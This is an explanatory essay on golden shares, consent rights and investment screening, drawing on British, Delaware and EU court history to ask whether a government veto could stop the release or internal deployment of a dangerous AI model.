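# Golden shares and special veto rights as a way to stop dangerous AI deployments

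## What a golden share is and what it would have to stop

A golden share is a share that carries special control rights, usually vetoes, out of proportion to its economic value. The holder is nearly always a government. British documents call it a special share, and Britain made it common when it sold its state industries in the 1980s. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case, in which a state privatises a company in a sector it regards as strategic and wants to keep some control over a few decisions. Britain holds such a share in the defence company BAE Systems, and France holds one in Thales.

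The idea has since entered debates about artificial intelligence, where a government might want to block the deployment of a dangerous model. Whether a golden share could do that depends on details of company law that are easiest to see in a very small case.

### One share in a million

Suppose a company called Northgate Harbour has issued a million shares at £1 each. Private investors own 999,999 of them and the government owns one. Northgate's charter, the founding document that sets the rules for running it, has two clauses about the government's share. One prohibits Northgate from selling the harbour unless the holder of that share agrees in writing. The other allows the holder to appoint one of the nine directors.

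A shipping line offers to buy the harbour. The other eight directors and all the private investors vote to sell, but the government refuses, so the sale is off.

The clause about the sale is a consent right, which means the company may not take a listed action without the holder's agreement. The holder vetoes an action by refusing consent. The veto can only block actions, so the government cannot use it to make Northgate dredge a channel or hire a safety officer. It also covers only the listed actions. If the directors lease the harbour to the shipping line for 99 years, the government's lawyers will have to argue that a lease is a sale, and they may lose.

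The clause about the board lets a government appoint a director, who has one vote and normally owes duties to the company. At Northgate, that director was outvoted eight to one. The seat is more useful for getting information than for voting, since directors see plans before the company carries them out.

Real golden shares combine these powers in many ways. *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the consultancy Oxera for the European Commission, separates rights over who may own a company from rights over what its managers may do. The British government's £1 share in the airports operator BAA gave it a say over the disposal of assets, while other provisions in BAA's articles stopped anyone from holding more than 15% of the shares. The distinction matters for AI because the power to keep a foreign buyer out of an AI developer does not give a government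 a say over which models the developer releases.

China's version, called a special management share, is typically a stake of about 1% in a subsidiary, with a board seat and a say over content. Other governments have held special rights over companies without owning a share. Oxera found examples in Italy, Spain and Portugal that rested on privatisation laws alone.

### Ordinary stakes and regulation

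An equity stake is ordinary ownership of part of a company. It gives votes in proportion to its size, but no veto unless someone adds one. If the government had bought 100,000 ordinary Northgate shares instead of its special share, it would have spent £100,000 and lost the vote on the harbour by 900,000 to 100,000.

A government that owned 10% or even 40% of an AI developer would probably not get to vote on whether to release a model. Stockholders vote on some major transactions, but the board and the managers under it make most business decisions, usually including product launches, so the government could first learn of a release from the news.

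Some writers on AI nevertheless call any minority government stake a golden share. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, uses the term this way in arguing against OpenAI's proposal to give the US government 5% of the company. A stake of that kind, like the government's holding in the chipmaker Intel, carries no veto by itself. R Street argues that minority ownership combined with political influence works as control whatever the percentage. That may well be right about politics, but one of its own examples shows why the legal difference is worth keeping. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, so that it could defeat a resolution on voting rights. It also relied on a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes. With a consent right over Renault's voting rules, it could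 have blocked the resolution without buying more shares.

Regulation differs from a golden share in that a regulator's power comes from a statute, applies to every company in the industry and needs no company's agreement. Oxera's *One share, one vote?* (2005) presents regulation as a potentially less restrictive way to reach the same public goals, and quotes the European Commission's complaint that special rights leave investors unsure what a government intends. For a dangerous technology, the larger drawback is that a golden share in one AI developer does not restrict its competitors.

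### Charter, contract or statute

Who can enforce a consent right depends on which document contains it. Delaware law is the first to look at for American AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of the company except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, an exception that does not mention contracts.

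That gap caused trouble for Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before going public, the bank signed an agreement requiring his approval for 18 categories of board action, from adopting a budget to liquidating the firm. A stockholder sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck down the approval rights. Ongun, Whoriskey and colleagues (2024), in *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms*, note the court's remark that the bank's board could have granted the same rights through a "golden share" of preferred stock, a class of shares with its own terms. The document that sets those terms forms part of the charter, so section 141(a) would not have invalidated the rights.

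Delaware's legislature then changed the statute. The new section 122(18) lets a company agree by contract with a current or prospective stockholder to seek consent before acting, as long as the agreement does not conflict with the charter. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the Moelis ruling on narrow grounds, without deciding whether Moelis's rights were valid. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that a void provision has no force from the start, while a voidable one stands unless somebody challenges it in time. The court held that the rights were at most voidable, because the charter could lawfully have contained them, and that the plaintiff, who sued nine years after the agreement, was too late.

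A government could therefore use either route today. The difference shows when the company goes ahead without consent:

- With a contract, the government sues as the other party to the bargain. Damages make up for lost money, and a government that objected to a model on safety grounds may have lost none. What it needs is an injunction, a court order to stop, and it needs the order before the release.
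- With a charter, section 124 of the Delaware Code lets a stockholder ask a court to block an act that the company has no power to do. The state's attorney general can also go to court over unauthorised business. The same section provides that an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it, so here too the safe course is to reach a judge first.
- With a statute, the state enforces the right itself, with whatever penalties the legislature has attached, and need not own a share. By then the special right looks much like regulation aimed at one company.

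Another advantage of putting the veto in the charter is that directors who ignored it would breach their fiduciary duty, which is their legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, that loyalty begins with keeping the company within its charter, and directors may not break the law to make a profit. Within those limits, directors have wide freedom. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

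The same duty constrains a government-appointed director. UK Government Investments' *Shareholder NED Induction Pack* (2023), a briefing from the body that looks after the British state's shareholdings, tells such directors that they may not agree in advance to vote as their appointer wishes. If a minister clearly wants an outcome that conflicts with the company's plans, the director may have to resign or take no part in the decision. As the holder of a golden share, however, the government can ordinarily refuse consent for its own reasons.

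### The American route through foreign investment

The US government has an established way to bargain for control rights when a foreign buyer seeks to acquire a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risk. The President can block a deal on its recommendation. Presidents have done so 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

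More often the companies accept conditions so that the deal can pass review. A contract setting out such conditions is called a national security agreement, and the U.S. Steel golden share came out of one. Some agreements require a security director, a government-approved board member who oversees a foreign-owned company's compliance with the national security terms. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions. But a CFIUS review starts with a foreign investment, and an American-owned AI developer's decision to release a model doesn't involve one.

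### Three things a veto might have to stop

"Deployment" covers three quite different acts, and a consent right that works against one may be useless against another.

In a hosted release, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. The developer can still tighten filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A golden shareholder who fails to block the launch may therefore have a second chance to limit the damage. But a veto over launching a model does not include the power to order its withdrawal, so the share's terms would have to make continued service depend on the shareholder's consent as well.

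An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, and the developer cannot see this happen. Belgium's golden share in the gas company Distrigaz gave the state a right to oppose sales of core assets after they had taken place. That can work for pipelines, because a court can order their return. Opposing a release of model weights even a day afterwards would achieve almost nothing, because injunctions against the developer do not reach the copies.

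Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is the mildest of the three. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. These models can also change continuously, with no launch date or version number to mark a decision. Outsiders see none of this unless the company chooses to tell them. This is an extreme case of information asymmetry, the gap between what management knows and what the holder of a veto or a board seat is told or can check.

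Companies also often use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been in use inside the companies before the public had them. A consent right over "public release" would not have covered that period. A right over "deployment" might have, because *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than a public or commercial release. But a holder relying on that broader meaning would still be arguing about the definition while the model was running.

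### Five questions

A veto needs a specific decision to block. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear controls, research ethics boards and export rules, places vetoes at decision points where control is still possible and argues that they must be binding. Selling a harbour is one such point, and so is publishing a model's weights, though the chance to block publication passes in minutes. When a company uses a model internally, it may be hard to say when the decision to do so was made.

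For a golden share, or any of the related rights, to stop a dangerous deployment, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

1. Does the right cover the act? A veto over mergers or factory closures does not reach a model release, and a veto over releases may not reach internal use.
2. Does the holder learn of the decision in time? For open weights, that means before the first download.
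3. Can the holder judge the danger? Somebody on the government's side has to understand the test results, and has to get all of them.
4. Will the holder act? A refusal may cost the company a great deal of money, and a government that hopes to gain from the company's success may prefer to say nothing.
5. Will anyone enforce the refusal? If the company goes ahead regardless, a court or an official has to stop it while stopping it is still possible.

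## How often governments have used golden shares

Britain is the easiest place to check whether a government will use its veto, because ministers there had to answer questions in Parliament about their golden shares. By November 1998 the government had issued 51 golden shares in privatisations and still held 20 of them, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of parliamentary debates.

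Vetoes are harder to count. In February 2000 an MP asked how often ministers had used their special rights in the past year. According to Hansard (2000), the Treasury minister Stephen Timms knew of three occasions. BG, Cable and Wireless, and ScottishPower had each asked for consent to a restructuring, and all three received it. Timms added that he could not be sure these were the only cases. The Independent once reported that the Treasury had trouble recalling how many golden shares it still owned, but eventually gave the number as fourteen.

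No refusals are known from that year. Oxera cites a 1998 article by the legal scholar Aileen McHarg, who found that the British government had only once blocked a takeover altogether by using, or even threatening to use, a special share. Less is known about the rest of Europe, because governments don't usually publicise these decisions. Portugal issued a formal veto in 2010, but such vetoes appear rare compared with the number of special rights. A 2004 European Commission survey, which Oxera also reports, found special rights in 141 companies, even after governments had abolished many others.

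Britain later gave up several of its golden shares, including those in BAA in 2003 and in National Grid and ScottishPower in 2004. But The Construction Index's *Government to take golden share in future nuclear new build projects* (2016) reported that the government planned to hold a special share in every new nuclear power project, to keep the plants out of undesirable foreign ownership.

### What ministers could block

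Most British special shares came with the same three clauses, which a Treasury minister listed in Hansard (1996):

- The government could redeem the share at any time for its face value, usually £1.
- No person or group acting together could hold more than 15% of the company, and the directors could remove the votes from any holding above that.
- Nobody could change these clauses without both a shareholders' resolution and the government's written consent.

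Some shares, mainly in defence companies, added rules on the nationality of directors, the sale of important assets or total foreign ownership.

A 15% cap lets a minister block a takeover by doing nothing, since the cap stays until the minister agrees to lift it. Companies could not know in advance when a minister would agree. One minister, asked when the government would use its rights, said it was not possible to define the circumstances beforehand (Hansard 1995).

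Some golden shares were permanent, usually for national security reasons. Others lasted a few years, to give a former state company time to recover before anyone could buy it.

None of these golden shares let ministers run the business. When MPs complained in 1989 that the government was giving up its influence over Jaguar, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, answered that the golden share had never given the government control over the location of plants, research or the development of new cars. Releasing an AI model is more like those decisions than like a takeover, so the British record offers only hints about how a government would use a veto over releases.

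### BP and Britoil

The British government privatised Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, in 1982. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the government's special share in the company would be "the most formidable deterrent" to a takeover by anyone the government considered unacceptable.

Unlike the standard golden share, this one let anyone buy Britoil's ordinary shares. Under article 71C of the company's articles of association (the British equivalent of a charter), the government gained its main power once a bidder had made a formal offer for more than half the shares or had gained control of that many. It could then call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everyone else on any resolution, as Lawson explained in Hansard (1988). The government could therefore choose the board even if a buyer owned nearly all of Britoil.

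BP tested this arrangement in the winter of 1987 by buying shares in Britoil. The minister Norman Lamont said the Treasury had not discussed the plan with BP before 8 December (Hansard, 1988). It was also unclear at first whether the purchases had triggered any of the government's rights. When he spoke, Lamont was still considering whether the circumstances listed in another clause, article 71B, applied.

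On 18 December the Treasury announced that "in present circumstances" it intended to use the share to prevent any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher repeated that qualification in a letter to the leader of the opposition (Thatcher, 1988). BP continued its bid, and by 1 February it had a deal to buy the 24% of Britoil owned by the American company Arco, which would bring its holding to nearly 54% (Hansard, 1988). Three days later the government followed the advice of the Director General of Fair Trading and decided not to refer the takeover to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition authority (Hansard, 1988).

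On 23 February, Lawson, who had become Chancellor, announced that the government would not use its special share as long as BP kept a series of promises (Hansard, 1988). BP would spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million in 1988. It would aim to raise the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%, move senior staff to Glasgow, and ensure that the takeover did not reduce the total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen. The government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors.

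John Smith, speaking for the Labour opposition, called this "window dressing" and pointed out that the share was supposed to protect Britoil's independence. Lawson replied, correctly, that he had promised to deter only unacceptable buyers, and said BP was acceptable. A veto that applies only to buyers the minister finds unacceptable gives no protection once the minister decides to accept one.

The share did give the government bargaining power. Lawson said the government could remove the entire Britoil board if BP broke its word. Ministers redeemed the share in July 1990. By then, according to the energy minister Peter Morrison in Hansard (1990), the reserves of Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5% and BP's Scottish workforce had grown by about 500. His opponents noted that the House of Commons Energy Committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and was not convinced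 that BP had honoured the spirit of its promises on jobs. When an MP asked what Morrison could do if BP cut its drilling after 1990, he said BP would be free to operate like any other international oil company.

Oxera mentions an allegation that poor drafting left the government unable to stop BP, and the articles make that partly plausible. Lawson could replace the board once BP had formally offered to buy more than half the shares, but he could not stop shareholders from selling to BP. Using the power could therefore have meant an open-ended fight with a majority owner, which is harder than withholding consent to a purchase.

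### Ford and Jaguar

The government issued its special share in Jaguar in August 1984, with the usual 15% cap on shareholdings and an expiry date of 31 December 1990 (Hansard, 1986). Until then, ministers could block any takeover simply by refusing to lift the cap.

In the autumn of 1989, General Motors and Ford were pursuing Jaguar. Prokesch (1989), in *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion*, reports that Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, preferred General Motors, which wanted a large stake but not a full takeover. On 31 October, Ridley told Parliament that he would agree to remove the cap, which was due to lapse in 14 months, if 75% of shareholders voted for it. He had not consulted Jaguar's management and thought it would have been wrong to do so. According to Hansard's *jaguar plc*, Egan heard the news at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before the announcement. Ford agreed to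 buy the company within days.

Ridley said he lifted the restriction because speculation about how he might use his powers was distorting the decisions of everyone involved, and because a share with a year left to run was a weak bargaining tool (Hansard, 1989). Labour's Bryan Gould asked what the point of a golden share was if the minister dispensed with it "as soon as it might serve a useful purpose". It is a fair question. Unlike Lawson with BP, Ridley had not tried to trade the share for promises, and he told MPs in December that he had received no assurances from Ford before or after lifting the restriction.

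In the same exchange (Hansard, 1989), Ridley said he did not particularly like special shares, because they might force him into a choice that "could be said to be partial". The same problem arises with AI, because a government that refuses to let one developer release a model helps that developer's competitors, whatever its motive. Some ministers would rather not have to make that decision.

Oxera repeats a report that the government used the threat of its golden share in Jaguar to favour Ford over General Motors in 1987. The parliamentary record doesn't support this. Ridley lifted the restriction in 1989, and he did so for every bidder. The timing may well have suited Ford, which wanted the whole company, but lifting the restriction was not a threat to veto General Motors.

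### The takeover that a share did stop

McHarg's single case concerned National Power, one of the two big electricity generators in England and Wales. In April 1996 the American utility Southern Company announced it was considering a deal with National Power, whose special share had a 15% cap and no expiry date.

On 2 May the trade secretary, Ian Lang, said he would keep the special shares in both National Power and its rival PowerGen because the electricity market was not yet fully competitive. According to The Independent, he had refused to meet Southern's executives beforehand. The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* reported that National Power's shares fell 32p to 527p. Southern conceded in a press release, *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996), that the government's position "blocks its intended transaction".

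This case does not count as a formal veto because Southern never made a bid, National Power's shareholders never voted on lifting the cap, and Lang never had to refuse a request.

Southern's takeover might have failed even without the golden share, though probably later and after more argument. The electricity regulator had warned that week that he would oppose it because Southern already owned a regional electricity company. In late April the government had also used ordinary merger law to block two bids by the generators for regional suppliers.

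### What happened when the shares expired

The best evidence that special shares deterred buyers comes from the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales. The government sold them in December 1990 and kept a special share in each, which protected a 15% cap on any one shareholder's stake. All 12 special shares expired on 31 March 1995.

Oxera found that within two years other companies had taken over or merged with 11 of the 12. Seven of the 11 buyers were American. Southern Company completed the first purchase in September 1995.

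Oxera also measured how investors reacted, using abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that movements in the wider market don't explain. Share prices jumped on 14 December 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering an offer for Northern Electric in expectation of the golden share's expiry. Northern's abnormal return that day was 10%, and the average for the other eleven companies was 6.6%. Investors seem to have concluded that more bids were coming. Northern's price dipped the next day, after the government said it would not give up its golden shares early. Prices did not react unusually on the expiry date itself, since investors had known it for years.

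The water industry helps show whether special shares had been holding back takeovers, since the 1995 surge might have had another cause. The government kept special shares in the ten large water and sewerage companies but none in the smaller companies that only supplied water. Buyers went after the smaller companies immediately, while the first bid for a large one came in March 1995, two months after most of the special shares expired. Only four of the ten large companies had been bought by the end of 2000, a slow pace that analysts at the time blamed on heavy investment needs and a stricter regulator.

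This is good evidence that caps work, but much weaker evidence that a veto over something like a model release would. Oxera expects caps to have the stronger effect because a cap is a flat prohibition that any bidder can read in the company's articles, while a veto depends on what an official decides. Oxera also had no information on how far governments had used approval or veto rights to influence management decisions in the companies it studied.

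### Embraer and Israel Chemicals

A case from outside Europe also ended without a formal veto. Brazil has a golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer that lets it veto a takeover or joint venture (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*). Boeing negotiated to buy 80% of Embraer's commercial aircraft business, in a deal that excluded most of Embraer's defence work. In January 2019 the Brazilian government said it would not veto the deal. Boeing pulled out in April 2020, and Brazil still had the share in 2025.

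Israel has a special state share in ICL, formerly Israel Chemicals, which extracts potash and other minerals from the Dead Sea. The Canadian fertiliser company PotashCorp sought control of ICL but gave up in 2013 in the face of political opposition, so Israel never had to issue a refusal. It is hard for outsiders to say how much the share contributed to PotashCorp's withdrawal, since a hostile government can obstruct a foreign buyer in other ways.

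### Why the number of vetoes says so little

A government that has never used its veto may have stopped every plan it disliked, or none of them. Suppose ten companies each need their government's consent for something it would dislike. If they are all certain that it would refuse, none of them asks, and the government has nothing to veto. If they are all certain that it would give in, they all ask and get consent. Formal vetoes happen mostly when companies are less certain and misjudge what the government will do.

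A low count is therefore compatible with a veto that deters and with a veto that its holder won't use. Other evidence can separate them:

- **Requests and consents.** A government that never refuses but receives many troubling requests probably isn't deterring anyone. The three British consents of 1999–2000 can't settle this without the drafts, because the companies may have changed their plans beforehand to please ministers.
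- **Abandoned plans.** Southern's press release is valuable because a company explained at the time why it was stopping. Internal documents would be better still, since companies have little reason to announce most of the ideas they drop.
- **Expiry.** If behaviour changes sharply when a right lapses, and similar companies without the right had behaved that way all along, the right was probably having an effect.
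- **Open challenges.** When a company goes ahead after the holder has said it will act, the next move is very informative. BP did this, and the government settled for promises.

On this evidence, the fixed caps on shareholdings deterred buyers, while ministers could not be relied on to enforce their discretionary rights. Lang refused to give way to Southern, but Lawson bargained his veto away and Ridley gave his up before anyone asked.

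For AI, some of these tests would be hard to run. Nobody would let a veto over dangerous models expire to see what developers then released. An abandoned release would also be ambiguous evidence, because the developer might have held the model back for its own reasons, such as poor test results or running costs. The most practical evidence would be a log of every model submitted for consent, with the test results, any changes the developer made and the government's reasons for agreeing. Britain kept no comparable record for its golden shares, and in 2000 its Treasury could not guarantee a complete list of one year's decisions.

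## European court rulings against golden shares

Britain's golden shares also had to comply with European law. The treaties of the European Union, which Britain belonged to until 2020, prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. In the late 1990s the European Commission, which enforces the treaties, began taking governments to the EU's Court of Justice over their special rights. Werner (2015), in *Why is the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted*, counts 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013. The government kept its arrangement in only two of these cases.

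### Why an unused veto can break the law

Suppose a Spanish company is considering buying 40% of Northgate Harbour, where the government holds a single share that lets it veto a sale of the harbour. The government could block a sale even if every other investor agreed, so the company might offer less for the shares or invest elsewhere.

When it announced three judgments on golden shares in June 2002, the Court of Justice explained that rules restrict the movement of capital if they are liable to put investors off. This applies even if the government treats foreign and domestic buyers alike and has never refused anyone. Belgium told the Commission in 1998 that its ministers had never used their golden shares, according to *Commission v Belgium* (2002), but it still had to justify having them.

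Legal scholars have found this first step hard to pin down. *Shareholders between the market and the State*, an article about the Volkswagen case, argues that the court has not produced a coherent test of what counts as a restriction. In practice nearly every golden share has counted as one, and the argument has been about whether the government could justify it. The court's questions run roughly as follows:

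1. Does the right make investment less attractive? If so, it is a restriction, and the government has to defend it.
2. Does it protect a public interest? Keeping energy flowing in a crisis qualifies, but the state's own financial interests never do. A government that relies on public security must also point to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Spain failed at this stage with a tobacco company and a commercial bank, as the Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) explains, because neither existed to provide a public service.
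3. Is the right proportionate? It has to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary.
4. Do companies know in advance when ministers may use it? France had a good reason for its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which was to secure fuel supplies. It lost because its decree did not specify the circumstances in which the minister would refuse consent.
5. Can a court check the decision? Spanish companies could sue, but the law gave judges no precise criteria to measure a minister's refusal against.

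The court is much harder on rules that single out foreigners. Portugal had capped how many shares other Europeans could buy in some privatised companies, and the court rejected the cap with little discussion.

### How Belgium won

Belgium had a golden share in SNTC, which owned energy pipelines, and another in Distrigaz. Each gave the energy minister two ways to intervene.

The first covered sales of pipelines and other strategic assets, along with mortgages on them and changes in their use. The company had to notify the minister beforehand, and the minister had 21 days to object that the plan harmed the national interest in energy. But the company did not have to wait for an answer, so the minister could object after the sale.

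The second concerned the board. The minister could appoint two government representatives, who attended meetings and gave advice but had no vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days. The four days ran from the meeting if the company had properly invited the representatives, and otherwise from the day one of them found out about the decision.

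The court viewed the limits on the minister's power favorably. The companies needed no prior approval, the minister had to act within strict deadlines, and the rights covered only strategic assets and specific decisions about them. The minister could step in only when energy policy was at risk and had to give formal reasons. Companies could ask Belgium's highest administrative court to suspend or annul the minister's decision.

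The Commission argued that Belgium could use long-term supply planning or a licensing system instead of a veto. The court was not convinced that either would let the government react fast enough in an emergency. It also thought that precise rules for every company in the sector might be more restrictive than a veto limited to specific situations.

### Britain's airports

Britain's share in BAA had few of the Belgian limits. BAA needed the transport secretary's written consent to wind itself up, dispose of a listed airport, or give up control of a subsidiary that owned one. The Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003) reproduces the clause, which sets no deadline for the secretary's answer and lists no grounds for refusal.

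Britain argued that the treaty did not apply to its golden share in BAA, because British company law allows any company to issue shares with different rights and BAA's articles were a private document. The Commission replied that the state had created the share through its legislative powers, so the court should judge it as an act of the state. The court ruled against Britain. It did not consider whether a public interest justified the share, because Britain had expressly declined to claim one.

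Britain would probably have lost anyway, because the court ruled against Spain the same day for giving officials a similarly open-ended power of approval. The choice between charter and statute, which matters a good deal in Delaware, also gave Britain no protection before the European court.

In September 2003 the government announced that it would redeem the share. According to *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, this did not satisfy the Commission because it had heard nothing about the separate 15% cap on shareholdings in BAA's articles.

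### Volkswagen

Germany lost its first case over Volkswagen but kept its veto. When it privatised the carmaker in 1960, it passed a law that let the state appoint two members of the supervisory board, capped each shareholder's votes at 20% of the total, and required an 80% majority at the shareholders' meeting for important decisions. The state of Lower Saxony, with almost 21% of the shares, could therefore block any of those decisions. Another rule required a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board to open or move a factory, so the workers' representatives, who held half the seats, could block such decisions.

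In 2007 the court ruled against the appointment right and against the combination of the voting cap with the 80% rule. One of its objections, which Werner regards as a sign of the court's free-market outlook, was that officials might defend general interests at the expense of the company and its other shareholders. A safety veto over an AI model would do exactly that, so it would count as a restriction under the court's test, but the government could still argue that the restriction was justified.

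Germany then repealed the appointment right and the voting cap but kept the 80% rule, arguing that the court had condemned the rule only in combination with the cap. The Commission sued again, with the support of Porsche, which wanted to take over Volkswagen. In 2013 the court ruled that Germany had done everything the first judgment required. Lower Saxony kept its veto, but it has to own about a fifth of Volkswagen to use it.

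*Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, says the two surviving measures both passed the proportionality test. Werner more accurately says that no government after Belgium passed it, and that the Volkswagen rule survived because the first judgment had not condemned it on its own. *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen* (2014) counts only fifteen cases, but it also finds just one in which a government justified its special rights.

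### Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale

Portugal used its golden shares in Portugal Telecom while the Commission's case against them was still before the court.

By then the state had sold all its shares in the company except 500 special ones, about one in every two million of the company's shares, according to the Court of Justice's *La detenzione di «golden shares» nella Portugal Telecom* (2010). Many important decisions needed a majority of the votes attached to those 500 shares. Any change to the articles of association needed the same majority, so nobody could remove the veto without the government's agreement.

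Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of a joint venture that controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's half. At the end of June 2010 Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to sell, but the Portuguese government used its golden shares to block the sale, as City AM's *PT’s golden shares ruled illegal by EU* reports. Telefónica extended its offer until 16 July, according to *EU rules against Portugal’s use of golden share in Brazil deal*.

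The court gave its judgment on 8 July, about a week after the veto. Portugal had argued that it needed the shares to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. The judges accepted that this could be a matter of public security, but found that Portugal had not explained how the shares would help. Neither the privatisation law nor the company's articles set out when the government could use the shares' special rights. The Vivo veto suggests why that mattered, because the sale of a Brazilian mobile operator had little to do with keeping Portugal's telephones working in a crisis.

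The judgment dealt with Portugal's right to hold the shares and did not cancel the veto. The trade publication Connectivity Business noted that the judgment left open whether it applied to Portugal's use of the shares the week before. According to RTTNews, Portugal had about three months to comply before the Commission could start a further case that might lead to daily fines. The government said it respected the decision but would look for ways to protect national interests within EU law. Some analysts took this to mean it would press Telefónica for concessions.

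On 28 July Portugal Telecom agreed to sell its half of the venture to Telefónica for €7.5 billion. The veto had delayed the agreement by four weeks, and the price had gone up by €350 million. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the veto rather than ordinary bargaining.

A government can therefore benefit from a veto that turns out to be unlawful. Telefónica was also lucky that the Commission had brought its case in 2008, before the veto. If the case had begun with the veto and taken as long, Telefónica would have waited more than two years for a judgment.

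Portugal had a more indirect veto at the energy company GALP. According to the Court of Justice's judgment, Portugal's special shares controlled the election of the chairman, whose approval some board decisions required. Portugal lost that case as well, in 2011. Portugal and Greece both eventually abolished their golden shares under the terms of their international bailouts.

### What a lawful release veto would need

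These rulings bind EU member states, so they would not restrain an American golden share. A European government that wanted a veto over AI releases could start from the Belgian model, which Tim Oswald calls a potential blueprint in *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Under that model, the government would list the acts it could block and the danger it meant to prevent, decide by a short deadline, give written reasons and let the developer appeal.

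The court counted it in Belgium's favour that companies could go ahead without waiting for permission. But an AI developer with the same freedom could notify the minister of an open-weight release and publish the weights the same day, so the government would need a way to make the developer wait.

Under Belgium's second procedure, a request from the government's representatives suspended a board decision for up to eight working days, and the court allowed this. Eight working days is not long to evaluate a new model, but representatives who attended every board meeting could start earlier, though they would still miss a release that never came before the board.

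The other way is to require approval before every release. The court has been suspicious of prior approval but has not ruled it out. In the Spanish case, it repeated that such a requirement can be proportionate if companies know the objective criteria in advance and can challenge a refusal. For instance, a government might require companies to get its consent before publishing the weights of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and specify the tests used to decide whether a model does so.

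Such criteria work best for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If a model passed every listed test and then did something alarming that nobody had tested for, the minister would have a weak legal position despite having a strong reason to refuse consent. A broader clause about serious threats to public safety would cover this case, but it would bring back some of the vagueness that lost France and Portugal their cases. The Belgian judgment leaves some room for a broader clause, because the court accepted "energy policy" as a limit on the minister's discretion without requiring a list of every possible emergency.

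### Why some governments gave up their shares easily

Some governments lost little when the court ruled against them. Werner (2017) argues that national reactions to the rulings depended mainly on whether the government had another way to protect the same interests. Britain had one at BAA, because the Civil Aviation Authority limited what the company could charge at its three London airports and the government controlled planning permission for new runways. Anyone who bought BAA would still have had to stay on good terms with ministers. Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback and resisted the court for years.

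France is a less clear example. In 1999 Elf Aquitaine was fighting off a hostile bid from its French rival TotalFina. The government announced that it would use its golden share to block any rescuer it did not want, especially a foreign one, and Elf agreed to the merger that September. The finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, said the new company would be big enough to be safe from British or American bidders. When the court struck down the golden share in 2002, France quickly gave it up. It could do so partly because the share had already helped secure the merger. ECGI, summarising Werner's later article, emphasises instead that France could fall back on its existing power to screen foreign investment in energy.

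Werner's explanation is plausible, but the later article tests it on only five countries. Germany also had other reasons to hold out, since the Volkswagen law had broad political support at home and gave workers a say over where the company built its factories.

### Italy's golden power

Investment screening now serves many of the purposes that golden shares used to serve in Europe. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 EU countries had screening laws. A new regulation, which the European Parliament approved on 19 May 2026 and the Council on 8 June, will require all 27 to have one. Oswald prefers screening because a government can use it to stop a particular risky buyer, while a golden share also deters harmless investors.

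Italy lost a golden share case in 2009. In 2012 it replaced its old regime with a law known as the "golden power", as Forvis Mazars' *The reform of the "Golden Power" and the balance of the transaction* explains. The law applies even when the government owns no shares. Companies in defence, energy, communications and a long list of technologies must notify the prime minister's office of certain transactions. The government can then approve them, impose conditions or refuse.

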